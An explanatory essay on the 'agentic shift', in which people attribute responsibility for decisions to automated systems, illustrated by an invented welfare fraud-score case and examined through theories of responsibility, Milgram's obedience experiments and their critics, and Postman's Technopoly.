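# The agentic shift: how people hand moral responsibility to automated systems

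## What is handed over when a machine decides

In the agentic shift, a person stops seeing himself as the author of his action and comes to see himself as carrying out someone else's decision. The term comes from Stanley Milgram, an American psychologist who studied obedience in the 1960s. The social critic Neil Postman later extended it to cases in which the "someone else" is a computer. Banks, hospitals, courts and welfare offices now rely on automated systems, meaning any software that produces a score, flag, recommendation or action on which a decision rests. These systems range from simple programs that apply a fixed list of rules to AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. When a decision that rests on one of these systems goes wrong, the people involved often say that the system made it.

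### A stopped payment

In an invented case, a welfare department has bought software that gives every claim a fraud score from 0 to 100 and puts a red flag on any claim above 80. A benefits officer opens a claim with a score of 87. She has forty more to get through that day, sees the flag, and stops the payment. The claimant cannot pay his rent. Two weeks later it emerges that he was entitled to the money. His employer had reported the same wages twice, which made his income look double what it was.

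When a claimant complains that his payment was stopped, the officer says that the algorithm flagged the claim, the vendor says that the score was only advice, and the manager says that the officer had the final word. All of this can be true. The contract may describe the score as advice, and stopping the payment may have required the officer's click. But the claimant still wouldn't know who is responsible for his lost rent.

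The vendor's reply has a real counterpart in Britain. According to the law reform charity JUSTICE's report *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has stressed that it does not make automated decisions and automates only rules-based processing steps. JUSTICE nonetheless concluded that automation was in many cases leading to significant errors in decisions. Automated processing can therefore determine the outcome of a decision even when it is not officially part of the decision-making.

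### Kinds of responsibility

Part of the confusion comes from the word "responsible", which can mean several things. Felt responsibility is how responsible the officer takes herself to be. Attributed responsibility is how responsible other people hold her, such as the claimant, her manager or a journalist who writes about the case, and it takes the form of blame when the outcome is bad. Moral responsibility concerns whether she deserves that blame, regardless of what she feels or others think. Legal responsibility concerns who must pay compensation, face a penalty or correct the decision. The officer might deserve blame without feeling responsible, or feel responsible for a mistake that nobody in her position could have caught.

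Scholars who write about AI often start from a list of kinds of responsibility by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses it to separate causal, role, legal and moral responsibility. Causal responsibility means only that someone or something was a cause of the outcome. Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as an officer's duty to check a claim before she stops it. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military teams of humans and machines, reproduces a version that phrases each kind as a question, including what made this happen, who is answerable for it, who is liable, and whose duty it was to act.

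People distinguish between kinds of responsibility when they assign it to humans and machines. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) reports a survey about bail decisions made with AI assistance. Participants assigned more task, authority, power and obligation to humans than to AI systems, but similar degrees of causal responsibility, blame, praise and liability to both. Asking people only who was responsible may therefore produce a different answer from asking whom they blame.

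To hold a defendant legally responsible for negligence in a common-law country, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed him a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused his harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. The officer's feelings are irrelevant. The defendant can also be someone other than the person who acted. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a necessary condition of liability, but *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, points out that a party can be vicariously responsible without having helped cause the harm. The standard example is an employer who is liable for an employee's negligence, so the department might owe the claimant compensation even if no manager did anything wrong.

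### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains. The control condition requires that the person acted with an adequate degree of freedom, and the knowledge condition requires that she was aware, in the relevant sense, of what she was doing. In Porter and colleagues' practical version, control means that she could realistically have chosen not to cause the outcome, and knowledge means that she was not acting in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. For blame, they add that she must have fallen short of some duty or standard of care.

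How much control the officer had depends on details that the manager left out. She had a good deal if her screen offered a button to continue the payment and she had ten minutes to look into the claim. She had much less if continuing a flagged payment required a supervisor's signature that took three days to get, though "the final word" could describe her role in either case.

Knowledge is harder to settle. The encyclopedia entry distinguishes between awareness of the act, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives. The officer knew that she was stopping a payment, and she could foresee that a man with no savings would suffer for it. She did not know that the wage record was wrong, and she may not have known that she could have phoned the employer.

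Ignorance often excuses, but not always. In the entry's example, a man presses a wall button that he takes for a light switch and starts a treadmill that a woman is standing on. She falls and breaks her arm. He seems to have an excuse, but it would be weaker, or he would have none, if he had thrown away the instructions unread or overlooked a warning sign above the button. Most philosophers hold that people are not fully excused for what they do out of ignorance if they are to blame for that ignorance. Likewise, the officer would have a weaker excuse, or none, if she had skipped the training session on how duplicate wage records inflate the score.

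Some philosophers hold that a person is directly to blame only if she consciously believed, as she acted, that she was doing wrong. Others reply that people could then escape blame simply by not thinking about what they do. This objection is especially strong for automated systems, because a large part of their appeal is that people don't have to think about each case.

### Handing over the work and handing over the responsibility

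Writers on AI use "delegation" in a narrower and a wider sense. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines it as the "transfer of task execution authority to a system", which covers only the work. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, define it to include transferring responsibility and accountability as well as dividing a job into pieces.

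A manager who gives an employee a task also gives her the duties that come with it, and normally keeps some responsibility for the result. Porter and colleagues argue that a machine can be given only the task, because an AI system cannot choose to act otherwise than it does and so cannot have duties. They consider talk of transferring moral responsibility to it illegitimate, and add that people and companies could use such talk to avoid their own responsibility. Tomašev and colleagues themselves say that fully autonomous agents would need to be trusted with moral decisions, and that present ones are severely lacking in the capacity to make them. Philosophers separately dispute whether some person can always fairly be held responsible for what a machine does, a problem they call the responsibility gap.

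British law draws a similar line. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows the Secretary of State's benefits decisions to be made by an officer or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The officer is therefore responsible for running the computer, which is a weaker requirement than being responsible for each decision. Parliament passed the Act long before anyone used machine learning on claims. A 2025 article in Counsel, a magazine for barristers, interprets the section as presuming human responsibility and suggests that fully automated decisions with little human oversight may be contrary to it.

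In the invented case, the department meant to hand over only the sorting of claims and leave the officer to judge whether the man had cheated. Neither she nor anyone else made that judgment, so it passed to the software without anyone deciding that it should.

### Four degrees of delegation

How much of the work passes to the system depends largely on what happens if the human does nothing. The benefits case could take four forms:

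| Degree | What the officer sees | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | A score beside the claim | The payment goes out |
| A flag that starts a process | A notice that the claim needs review | The claim waits for a review |
| A default that stands unless overridden | A notice that the payment will stop at midnight | The payment stops |
| Full delegation | Nothing, or a record afterwards | The payment has already stopped |

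The DWP's Advances Model, in use since around 2022, belongs in the second row. According to Counsel, it gives a risk score to people who ask for an advance on Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, and flags those above a threshold for staff to review. Full delegation is also well established. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes that computer systems in a number of countries carry out much of the decision process for student loans, social benefits, tax returns and speeding tickets. The entry cites Bovens and Zouridis, who found that responsibility for such decisions had moved from "street-level" officials to the managers and computer experts who turn policy into code. In Australia, the social security guide on the Services Australia website lists a provision that lets the Secretary arrange for computer programs to make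 decisions.

The degree of delegation in practice may differ from the degree on paper. Suppose the officer must write a paragraph whenever she ignores a flag but nothing when she follows one, and her manager counts how many claims she closes in a day. The score is still advice under the contract, but for her it works much like a default, so the vendor's reply is weaker than it seems.

It also matters whether anyone can undo the result. Tomašev and colleagues argue that irreversible actions call for stricter controls than reversible ones. An official can close an unnecessary review with little harm done, but repaying a claimant after two weeks may not get back the flat they lost.

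### Three meanings of "the algorithm flagged it"

The officer's sentence can be a causal report, a justification or an excuse, and different facts would make each of them true.

As a causal report, it means that the flag helped to stop the payment. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the result. The flag passes if it, the officer's click and the department's rules were together enough to stop the payment, and the click and the rules would not have been enough without it. It fails if the officer had already decided to stop the payment before she saw the score. Her click passes the same test, so it is still a cause of the stopped payment even when the report about the flag is true.

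The philosopher J. L. Austin drew the distinction between justifying and excusing an act in *A Plea for Excuses* (1956). Someone who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was bad, while someone who excuses it admits that it was bad but denies full responsibility. In Austin's example, a person who has dropped a tea-tray could justify it by saying that an emotional storm was about to break out, or excuse it by saying that there was a wasp.

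As a justification, the officer's sentence means that the system is reliable and that she was right to follow it. She was right only if a flag is good enough evidence for the particular step she took, which a high accuracy figure does not establish. To use invented figures, suppose that 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and that the software catches 90 percent of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones. It will flag 90 fraudulent claims and 495 honest ones, so only about 15 percent of the flagged claims are fraudulent. Such a flag may well justify asking a claimant for his payslips, but it hardly justifies stopping his money. Reliability can also vary between groups. According to Counsel, the DWP's own fairness analyses of the Advances Model showed statistically significant disparities by age, reported illness, nationality and couple status.

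Used as an excuse, the sentence means that stopping the payment was wrong but was not her doing, or not entirely. That would be true if she lacked control or knowledge. For example, the payment might have stopped whatever she clicked, or the screen might have hidden the wage records and she had no reason to suspect an error. The software's general reliability is not enough to excuse her, because a person who chooses to follow a reliable tool still makes the decision.

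The two defences are hard to reconcile. The officer justifies herself by saying that following the flag was her own sound decision, but excuses herself by saying that the decision was not really hers. The sentence alone does not make clear which she means, and she may not have settled on one.

### Diffusion and displacement

Psychologists describe two ways in which people can come to feel less responsible for an act. In diffusion of responsibility, each person feels less responsible because others share in the act or could have acted. John Darley and Bibb Latané made the idea well known through their research on why bystanders to an emergency may fail to help. The officer, the manager and the vendor's engineers could each feel that they played a small part, until hardly anyone feels responsible for the whole. In displacement of responsibility, a person assigns responsibility for her own act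 to an authority or, here, to a machine. The officer does this if she thinks that the system decided and she merely processed the result. Unlike diffusion, displacement can happen when only one person is involved. Both terms describe what people feel or claim, and neither implies that anyone's moral responsibility has actually shrunk.

Four competing accounts describe what happens when someone in the officer's position acts on a machine's output. In the first, which Postman took from Milgram, she feels like an instrument of the system and so does not experience the decision as her own. In the second, she knows that she decided, and she points to the score because it protects her. In the third, she simply makes a mistake, by trusting the score more than it deserves or by letting her attention lapse, a pattern researchers call automation bias. In the fourth, which is about the people who judge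 her, they blame her whatever she felt, because she was the human closest to the stopped payment.

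## Milgram's agentic state and the dispute over it

The account that Postman took from Milgram began with experiments at Yale University in the early 1960s, in which a scientist told ordinary people to give a stranger increasingly painful electric shocks. In the best-known versions, most of them obeyed. Milgram published the first result in 1963 and set out the agentic state as his explanation in a 1974 book. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment with broadly similar results, but many psychologists reject his explanation.

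### The first experiment

In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) reported on 40 men aged 20 to 50 from New Haven and the surrounding towns. They included postal clerks, teachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers, and each received $4.50 to take part in what he thought was a study of memory and learning. At the laboratory, each man met an experimenter in a grey technician's coat and a mild-mannered accountant who seemed to be another volunteer but was working for Milgram. The participant and the accountant drew slips of paper to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner. Both slips were marked "Teacher", so the accountant always became the learner.

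The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. The teacher sat at a shock generator with 30 switches, which rose from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The experimenter gave the teacher a sample shock of 45 volts to convince him that the machine worked. The teacher's job was to test the learner on a list of word pairs and shock him for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time.

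In reality the learner received no shocks and gave his answers from a script. In this first version he made no sound until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, then went silent. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer and carry on.

If the teacher balked, the experimenter had four standard replies, or prods, which he used in order:

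1. "Please continue" or "Please go on."
2. "The experiment requires that you continue."
3. "It is absolutely essential that you continue."
4. "You have no other choice, you must go on."

The session ended if the teacher still refused after the fourth prod. Refusing would not lose him his payment, since the experimenter had told him that the money was his whatever happened.

Of the 40 men, 26 continued to the last switch, at 450 volts, and the other 14 refused to go on between 300 and 375 volts. Milgram had asked 14 Yale psychology students to predict the outcome, and on average they expected 1.2 percent of people to reach the last switch. The men who obeyed were often in distress. Participants sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their flesh, and 14 of the 40 had fits of nervous laughter. Many said they disapproved of what they were doing but did it anyway, and Milgram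 set out to explain this gap between judgment and action.

### What happened when the arrangement changed

In his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram reported about twenty variations on the experiment. In most of the later ones, the learner protested. He grunted at 75 volts, demanded at 150 that the experimenter let him out, and was screaming by 270. Milgram had added the protests because almost everyone in a pilot study without them continued to the highest shock level.

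The proportion who obeyed depended heavily on the arrangement. According to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, an online teaching resource, the rate ranged from 0 to 92.5 percent, and a later meta-analysis put the average at about 43 percent. The famous 65 percent comes from one arrangement and is not a general rate of obedience. Milgram's book describes some of the variations most relevant to the theory, and *Milgram Revisited* (Smeulers, 2020), a review of the experiments, describes others.

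| Arrangement | Participants who obeyed to the end |
|---|---|
| The first version of 1963 | 26 of 40 |
| The participant gives the word test while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| The participant must push the learner's hand onto a shock plate | 30 percent |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to go on | None |

Obedience also dropped sharply when the experimenter was absent. The two-experimenter case is the most striking, because an authority was still telling the participant to continue. Milgram concluded that people need to see a clear ranking. Who ranks higher matters much more than by how much, and when two equal authorities contradict each other, people have no clear superior to obey.

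The participants who only gave the word test later said that the man who pulled the switch was responsible. He was supposedly another volunteer and had no authority over them, so their excuse is closer to diffusion of responsibility than to feeling like an authority's instrument. Milgram thought this division of tasks was typical of modern organisations, where most people contribute to a harmful result without carrying out the final act.

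Another variation tested whether the experiment merely gave people an excuse to be cruel. The experimenter let participants choose any shock level and assured them that all the switches were acceptable. On average they chose level 3.6 out of 30, so a wish to hurt probably did not drive people to 450 volts in the other versions.

### How a person enters the agentic state

Milgram began his theory with evolution, arguing that hierarchical groups defend themselves and divide up work better than groups whose members all go their own way. He inferred that humans are born with a potential for obedience, which society then develops, much as it develops the inborn capacity for language.

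Milgram then turned to cybernetics, the study of control and regulation, and imagined a set of simple automata that each look after their own needs. To live side by side, they need an inhibitor that stops them from attacking their own kind. Milgram thought conscience was the human form of this inhibitor. To work together as one system, the automata must also give up some control to a coordinator, and the inhibitor must not interfere with the coordinator's instructions. He compared a system whose members keep full control to a train made of five trams with speed limits of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 miles an hour, which can go no faster than the slowest tram. From this he concluded that a person must have an autonomous mode, in which his conscience checks his own impulses, and a second mode, in which it does not check instructions from above in the same way.

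A person experiences this second mode as the agentic state, in which he sees himself as an agent for carrying out another person's wishes. Milgram allowed that a person has some choice about whether to see himself this way. But he thought the tendency to do so was extremely strong in the right circumstances, and that a person could not freely reverse the shift once he had made it.

Family, school and work teach people to obey long before they enter a laboratory. A parent who tells a child not to hit smaller children is also teaching the child to obey parents. Schools and employers reward compliance, most effectively through promotion. In modern societies, they also teach people to respond to a rank, title or uniform even when they do not know the person who has it.

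Several things in the immediate situation then trigger the shift:

- The person perceives someone as a legitimate authority. This depends on the authority's position in the situation and not on prestige, so a theatre usher qualifies. Appearance is usually enough.
- He becomes part of that authority's system. Someone who watches a parade does not turn left when a colonel shouts the order. Milgram's participants entered the system by volunteering, which gave them a sense of commitment.
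- The instructions make sense for that kind of authority. A captain can order a soldier into danger, but he can't order him to embrace his girlfriend.

In Milgram's theory, the agentic state makes a person likely to obey, and a specific command then triggers the act. The state is therefore distinct from obedience, because a person can be in it without receiving any orders.

### What changes, and what keeps him there

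A person in the agentic state pays close attention to the authority and much less to anyone else. Many of Milgram's participants came to see the learner as little more than an obstacle to getting on well with the experimenter. The person also accepts the authority's description of the situation. The experimenter described a scientific study in which the shocks were painful but harmless, and under that description it made sense to continue.

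For Milgram, the most far-reaching change is that the person feels responsible to the authority but not for the content of what the authority tells him to do. He still has a moral sense, but he applies it to how well he performs his task. A benefits officer in this state might feel guilty about falling behind with her claims but feel nothing about a payment she stopped by mistake. The act also has no effect on how the person sees himself, because it seems to come from someone else's motives. Milgram insisted that "I was just doing what I was told" is usually an honest report of this attitude, not an alibi people make up afterwards.

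Milgram used the term "binding factors" for what keeps a person in the agentic state even when he wants to leave it. The first is the gradual sequence of the shocks. Someone who stops at 300 volts has to admit that the earlier shocks were wrong too, which he can avoid by going on. The second is etiquette. The participant has promised to help, and he cannot refuse without implying that the experimenter is incompetent or worse, so he fears looking arrogant and rude. Milgram suggested that sceptical readers try greeting a revered professor by his first name. The third is the anxiety that people have learned to feel at the thought of defying authority. Milgram observed that it largely disappeared as soon as a participant had refused.

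### Strain and how people relieve it

Milgram attributed the participants' distress to strain between the two modes. The learner's cries were upsetting. Hurting him also went against the participants' values and self-image, and some feared that he would retaliate or sue. Strain was lower when a buffer separated the act from its effects. The shock generator was one such buffer, because flicking a switch takes no more effort at 450 volts than at 15.

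The theory can be written as a comparison between the binding factors (B), the strain (s) and the mechanisms that relieve it (r):

- Obedience: B > s − r
- Disobedience: B < s − r

The formula is a summary and cannot be used for calculation, since Milgram gave no units for any of the three quantities. It mainly shows how a person can suffer great strain and still obey, if he finds enough relief.

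Participants relieved their distress in many ways. Some turned away or read the word pairs loudly enough to drown out the protests. Others pressed the switch as briefly as they could, or stressed the right answer as they read out the choices. In one experiment, participants gave lower shocks than they reported. Some blamed the learner for being stupid. Even arguing with the experimenter could help a participant continue, because it let him see himself as someone who opposed the shocks.

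Some participants directly asked the experimenter to take responsibility. One man, at 375 volts, was convinced that something had happened to the learner and repeatedly asked the experimenter to check on him. He then asked whether the experimenter accepted all responsibility. When the experimenter said he did, the man read quickly through the rest of the list until he reached 450 volts. This is the book's clearest example of someone handing over responsibility. But the man was still thinking about responsibility late in the session, which fits poorly with the idea that he had lost all sense of it when he entered the agentic state.

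### "The experiment requires that you continue"

The second prod mentions no person. Milgram saw its effect as an example of "counter-anthropomorphism", his term for treating something that humans made and maintain as if it were an impersonal force beyond anyone's control. When the experimenter said that the experiment required them to go on, participants did not ask whose experiment it was, or why its designer's wishes should count for more than the learner's suffering. One participant kept repeating, "It's got to go on." Milgram pointed out that it had to go on only because another man, like the participant, wanted it to.

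The officer's statement that "the algorithm flagged it" similarly leaves out the people who chose the software and set the threshold at 80. But Milgram was writing about institutions and authorities, and he defined the agentic state in terms of another person's wishes.

### A theory that came after the results

In his 1963 paper, Milgram explained his first result by listing features of the situation, such as Yale's reputation, the apparent value of the research, the participant's sense of obligation and the lack of time to think. The paper does not include the theory of the agentic state. He published that theory long after he finished the experiments, so their results can illustrate it, but they did not test predictions made from it in advance.

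The theory is also hard to refute with this kind of evidence. Milgram took calm obedience as a sign that a person was fully in the agentic state, anxious obedience as a sign that he was only partly in it, and refusal as a sign that strain had ended it. Almost any behaviour fits one of these descriptions. To test whether the state exists, researchers need evidence of what participants felt or believed that does not depend on whether they obeyed.

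### How participants divided the responsibility

Some evidence against the agentic state comes from Milgram's own data, which Thomas Blass discussed in 1996. After the experiment, participants divided responsibility for the learner's suffering among the learner, the experimenter and themselves. If obedient participants had felt like mere instruments, they should have assigned most of it to the experimenter. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports that they assigned him only slightly more than they assigned themselves. Participants who disobeyed held themselves mainly responsible.

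Grzyb and Dolinski, two Polish psychologists who defend the agentic state, reply that participants made this judgment after the experiment, when they had had time to reflect and blame themselves. They might have answered differently while sitting at the generator. The objection is reasonable, but it also weakens Milgram's case, because the remarks about only doing what they were told come from interviews after the experiment too. The difference between obedient and disobedient participants is in the direction Milgram would expect, but it could be a result of what they had done, since a person who went to 450 volts has more reason to blame others as well than one who stopped.

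### The order that failed

Critics such as Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam have pointed to the wording of the prods. The first, "Please continue", is a request, and the next two state that continuing is necessary. Only the fourth, which tells the participant that he has no choice, is plainly an order. As Grzyb and Dolinski summarise the objection, the first three prods generally worked and the fourth always led to refusal. Someone who saw himself as an instrument of the experimenter's will should have responded best to the fourth.

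They answer that a polite request from an authority can amount to a command, as an employer's often does. They also say that the fourth prod broke a promise that participants could withdraw at any time. This second point is weaker for the original experiment, because the promise Milgram recorded in 1963 was that participants could keep the money whatever happened. A better explanation for the fourth prod's failure may be that the experimenter used it only on people who had already resisted the other three. These were the least obedient participants, and they heard it when they were least willing to obey, so its failure is weak evidence of how the others would have reacted.

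Recordings in Yale's archive show that the experimenter did not always keep to the script. Smeulers recounts that the experimenter made up more forceful prods, continued beyond the fourth, and at times left the room and pretended to have spoken to the learner. The writer Gina Perry, who listened to the tapes, thought some of this sounded more like bullying than a test of obedience. Milgram had meant to study willing obedience, given without threats. But people the experimenter wore down may have continued because they were tired of arguing, without feeling any less responsible.

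### Did participants believe that the shocks were real?

If participants had seen through the deception, their obedience would need no special explanation. Milgram addressed this with a questionnaire he sent out about a year later. Three-quarters of respondents said they had believed they were giving painful shocks, and about a fifth said they had had serious doubts. In one version of the experiment with audible protests, 58 percent of the believers had obeyed to the end, so leaving out the doubters made little difference. David Rosenhan, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, repeated the experiment with an independent interviewer who pressed participants on whether they had been fooled. By his strict criteria, 60 percent had been fooled, and 85 percent of those had obeyed fully.

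A later study of interviews from immediately after the sessions gives a different impression. The sociologists Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 recordings, 46 of them with participants who had gone to the end. Jarrett (2017) reported their findings in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous*. The obedient participants gave these explanations at least once, and many gave more than one:

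| Explanation | Share of obedient participants |
|---|---|
| The learner had not really been harmed | 72 percent |
| They were following instructions | Just under 60 percent |
| The experiment was important | Under 25 percent |
| They were fulfilling a contract | About 10 percent |

Milgram responded to such evidence by arguing that people who have just done something terrible have a motive to deny it. Their disbelief could be a result of obeying rather than the reason for it, and the interviews don't show which. Participants could also doubt the danger without doubting the shocks. One told the interviewer, "If it was that serious you woulda stopped me." He may well have believed that the shocks were real, but he relied on the experimenter to judge whether they were dangerous. This fits Milgram's idea that people accept an authority's definition of the situation, but it also fits simple misplaced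 trust, and a person can misplace trust without feeling that the act is someone else's.

### Engaged followership

Reicher, Haslam and Smith (2012) proposed the best-known alternative to the agentic state, engaged followership, in *Working Toward the Experimenter*. They argue that participants identified with the experimenter and the scientific community he represented, and actively worked towards a goal they thought worthwhile, rather than handing him responsibility and passively obeying. Participants who identified more with the learner and the wider community were more likely to stop. If this is right, an obedient participant has adopted the authority's purpose as his own, as would an officer in the benefits office who stops payments because she believes in the fight against fraud.

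The theory could explain why obedience varied so much between versions of the experiment. Reicher and colleagues found that obedience was higher in versions that encouraged people to identify with the experimenter and lower in versions that encouraged them to identify with the learner. However, their ratings of identification came from people who had read descriptions of the versions, not from Milgram's participants. Grzyb and Dolinski object that in the most widely cited version, the raters expected more identification with the learner than with the experimenter, yet obedience was among the highest. One exception does not overturn a correlation across many versions, but this one is awkward for the theory because the version is so widely cited.

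The interviews are a bigger problem for engaged followership, because fewer than a quarter of the obedient participants mentioned the importance of the experiment, and only six of all 91 participants used the word "science" or "scientific". Supporters of the theory have relied on a later survey, in which many participants said they were glad to have contributed to research. Jarrett notes that participants filled it in after learning the experiment's real purpose, which gave them a new reason to see themselves as helping science.

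Grzyb and Dolinski ran their own experiment with colleagues and found that obedience was just as high when they presented the memory study as commercial market research. They also argue that committed followers would not have needed so much prodding or suffered so much stress. That argument is less convincing, because a person can believe in a cause and still find it painful to hurt someone for it. Milgram's theory faces a similar difficulty, since he had to explain why people who had supposedly given up responsibility trembled and protested.

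### Refusing to someone's face

Nestar Russell and Raphaël Künstler proposed in 2024 that many participants continued because they were afraid of a face-to-face confrontation with the experimenter. Milgram had treated this fear as a binding factor, but their explanation gives it a larger role. As Grzyb and Dolinski report, Künstler divided the conditions into two groups according to whether a participant could stop without such a confrontation. An average of 54.61 percent completed the shocks in conditions where stopping required a confrontation, compared with 11.25 percent where it did not.

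A defender of Milgram can reply that he had already described this fear, including the participant's worry about appearing "arrogant, untoward, and rude". But the two explanations lead to different conclusions about responsibility. A man who is too embarrassed to refuse may still know that he is the one hurting the learner. In Milgram's theory, embarrassment only keeps him in a state in which he no longer feels responsible, whereas Künstler's result can be explained without that state.

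The comparison has limits, because the conditions differed in other ways too. An absent experimenter cannot be offended, but he also cannot watch the participant, and he may seem to have less authority. Fear of confrontation also does not easily explain the results of the version in which the participant only gave the word test. He still had to defy the experimenter to refuse, yet 37 of 40 participants continued to the end, compared with 26 of 40 in the first experiment. Distance from the harmful act, or having someone else to hold responsible, must have made it easier to continue.

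### Teachers and examiners

Grzyb and Dolinski tried to test the role of responsibility directly. They noticed that the "teacher" in Milgram's experiment examines the learner and punishes his mistakes but never teaches him anything, so he can regard the mistakes as the learner's own fault. They predicted that someone who had actually taught the learner would feel partly responsible for his errors, be less likely to enter the agentic state, and obey less.

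The researchers recruited 80 people in Poland, half of them women, and assigned 40 to each of two conditions. The learner, again working with the researchers, had to memorise eight pairs of syllables. He studied them alone in the examiner condition, while in the teacher condition the participant taught him for about eight minutes, until he answered quickly and without mistakes. The experimenter then brought out the shock generator, and from that point the procedure was the same for everyone. For ethical reasons, the researchers ended it at the tenth switch, 150 volts, and told participants at least three times that they could withdraw.

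Ninety percent of the examiners (all but four) and 77.5 percent of the teachers (all but nine) went to 150 volts. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Teachers had 2.61 times the odds of refusing, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.73 to 9.32, so the data are compatible with anything from slightly lower to much higher odds for teachers. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured no difference in full obedience by a factor of about seven.

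The teachers did need significantly more prods to continue than the examiners (median 0.5 versus 0, p = 0.025). Earlier research on Milgram's sessions found that participants who needed prodding early were the most likely to refuse later. Grzyb and Dolinski therefore suspect that more teachers would have refused if the experiment had continued beyond 150 volts.

That is possible, but Grzyb and Dolinski's claim that a few minutes of teaching "tremendously influenced" later behaviour goes well beyond these results. They did not ask participants how responsible they felt, so they cannot show that a change in responsibility caused the extra hesitation. The teachers had also spent time with the learner and may simply have liked him more. Grzyb and Dolinski cite earlier studies in which friendly contact made no difference, but acknowledge that ruling this out would take further conditions, such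 as one in which the pair first solve a puzzle together. In addition, Milgram's theory is about feeling responsible for giving the learner a shock, which is different from feeling responsible for his mistakes.

### What survives of the theory

Milgram described the situation better than he described the state of mind. It is well established that ordinary people will do serious harm when instructed to, and that small changes in the arrangement can make nearly all of them continue or nearly all of them stop. His binding factors have also held up. The gradual steps, the promise to help and the awkwardness of refusing are plausible reasons why people carried on with something they thought wrong, and Künstler's comparison suggests the awkwardness mattered a great deal.

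The evidence for a loss of responsibility is much weaker. Many participants said they were following instructions, and some visibly relaxed when the experimenter accepted responsibility. But obedient participants assigned themselves almost as much responsibility as they assigned him. This supports a partial and uneven shift, in which people feel less responsible but still feel some responsibility. It does not support the idea of a distinct state that people enter and cannot freely leave, which Smeulers says scholars generally find unconvincing. The results can also be explained without Milgram's idea of people as automata.

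These parts of the theory lead to different predictions about automated systems. A benefits officer who ignores a red flag from the software does not have to face the embarrassment of contradicting someone in person. If embarrassment was the main reason people obeyed in Milgram's laboratory, a computer should influence people much less than his experimenter did, unless they expect a manager to ask why they ignored it. If people can instead hand over part of their responsibility to anything that seems entitled to decide, a computer may influence them even when they don't expect a manager to question them.

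## Postman's extension of the agentic shift to computers

People treat computers as entitled to decide, as Neil Postman argued in *Technopoly* (1992). Postman taught communication at New York University and used "technopoly" to mean a culture that looks to technology for its authority. In a chapter on computers, he borrowed Milgram's term "agentic shift" and gave it his own definition, in which "humans transfer responsibility for an outcome from themselves to a more abstract agent".

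Milgram uses "agent" for the person who carries out someone else's wishes, while Postman uses it for whatever receives the responsibility, such as a computer. Milgram was describing how people see themselves, and Postman mainly how they see a machine.

Technology companies and business writers now also use "agentic shift" to mean the move from programs that answer questions to AI agents that carry out tasks. A manager can use these agents and still feel responsible for every result, and Postman's shift can happen without them, as when a clerk hands responsibility for a decision to a printed score. The technology critic Watters, in *Authoritarianism and the Agentic State (and Andor)*, points out that companies market AI agents as a way to gain personal control, whereas Milgram defined the agentic state as the opposite of autonomy.

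### From computer viruses to computer decisions

Postman's argument starts from a network failure. In November 1988 a program spread to about six thousand computers on and around ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, and clogged them. It was a "worm", which runs on its own, but journalists called it a "virus", the term for a program that attaches itself to others. Raymond Gozzi, who studied the news coverage, found that newspapers described the computers as infected and wrote of quarantines and vaccines. Postman thought this was more than colourful language. His reasoning can be set out in three steps:

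1. If a computer can fall ill, it can also be healthy, and a healthy computer can think clearly and make decisions. People who talk this way treat it as something with a will, intentions and reasons.
2. Something with a will, intentions and reasons can be responsible for what it decides. "We use the computer to calculate" turns into "The computer calculates", and the people who use it drop out of the sentence.
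3. An official who reports the result is then only a messenger, and there seems to be no reason to blame him or anyone else.

Postman gives the example of a bank teller who cannot tell a customer his balance because "the computers are down". He took this to imply that nobody at the bank is responsible. But the teller may only be explaining why she can't see the balance, and the customer can believe her and still hold the bank responsible for keeping its computers running. People can also say that a car "refuses" to start without believing that it has reasons. The way people talk is not enough to show whether they have transferred responsibility or are using a figure of speech.

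Postman did show that at least one specialist meant such talk seriously. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", claimed that even his thermostat had three beliefs: that the room was too hot, too cold or just right. Yet few people would blame a thermostat for a cold room, even if they thought it had beliefs, so separate evidence is needed to show that people who think machines can think also hold them responsible.

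### "It is God's will"

Postman's observations about authority are more persuasive. He became a university administrator late in his career, and was amazed at how obediently people accepted explanations that began "The computer shows" or "The computer has determined". He thought these phrases had roughly the same effect as "It is God's will". Someone who announces God's will presents himself as a messenger who did not make the decision and cannot change it, and his listeners cannot question whoever did. A claimant who hears that the computer has stopped his payment is in much the same position. Postman likened such people to Josef K., the character in Kafka's *The Trial* who never learns what his crime is or who has accused him.

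The comparison with God describes the effect on the listener well, but it does not fit the decision itself, because people wrote the program and chose the data, and they, unlike God, can be asked to list their assumptions. Postman named the questions that listeners fail to ask, all of which have answers in the benefits office: who put the data in, for what purpose, for whose convenience, and on what assumptions.

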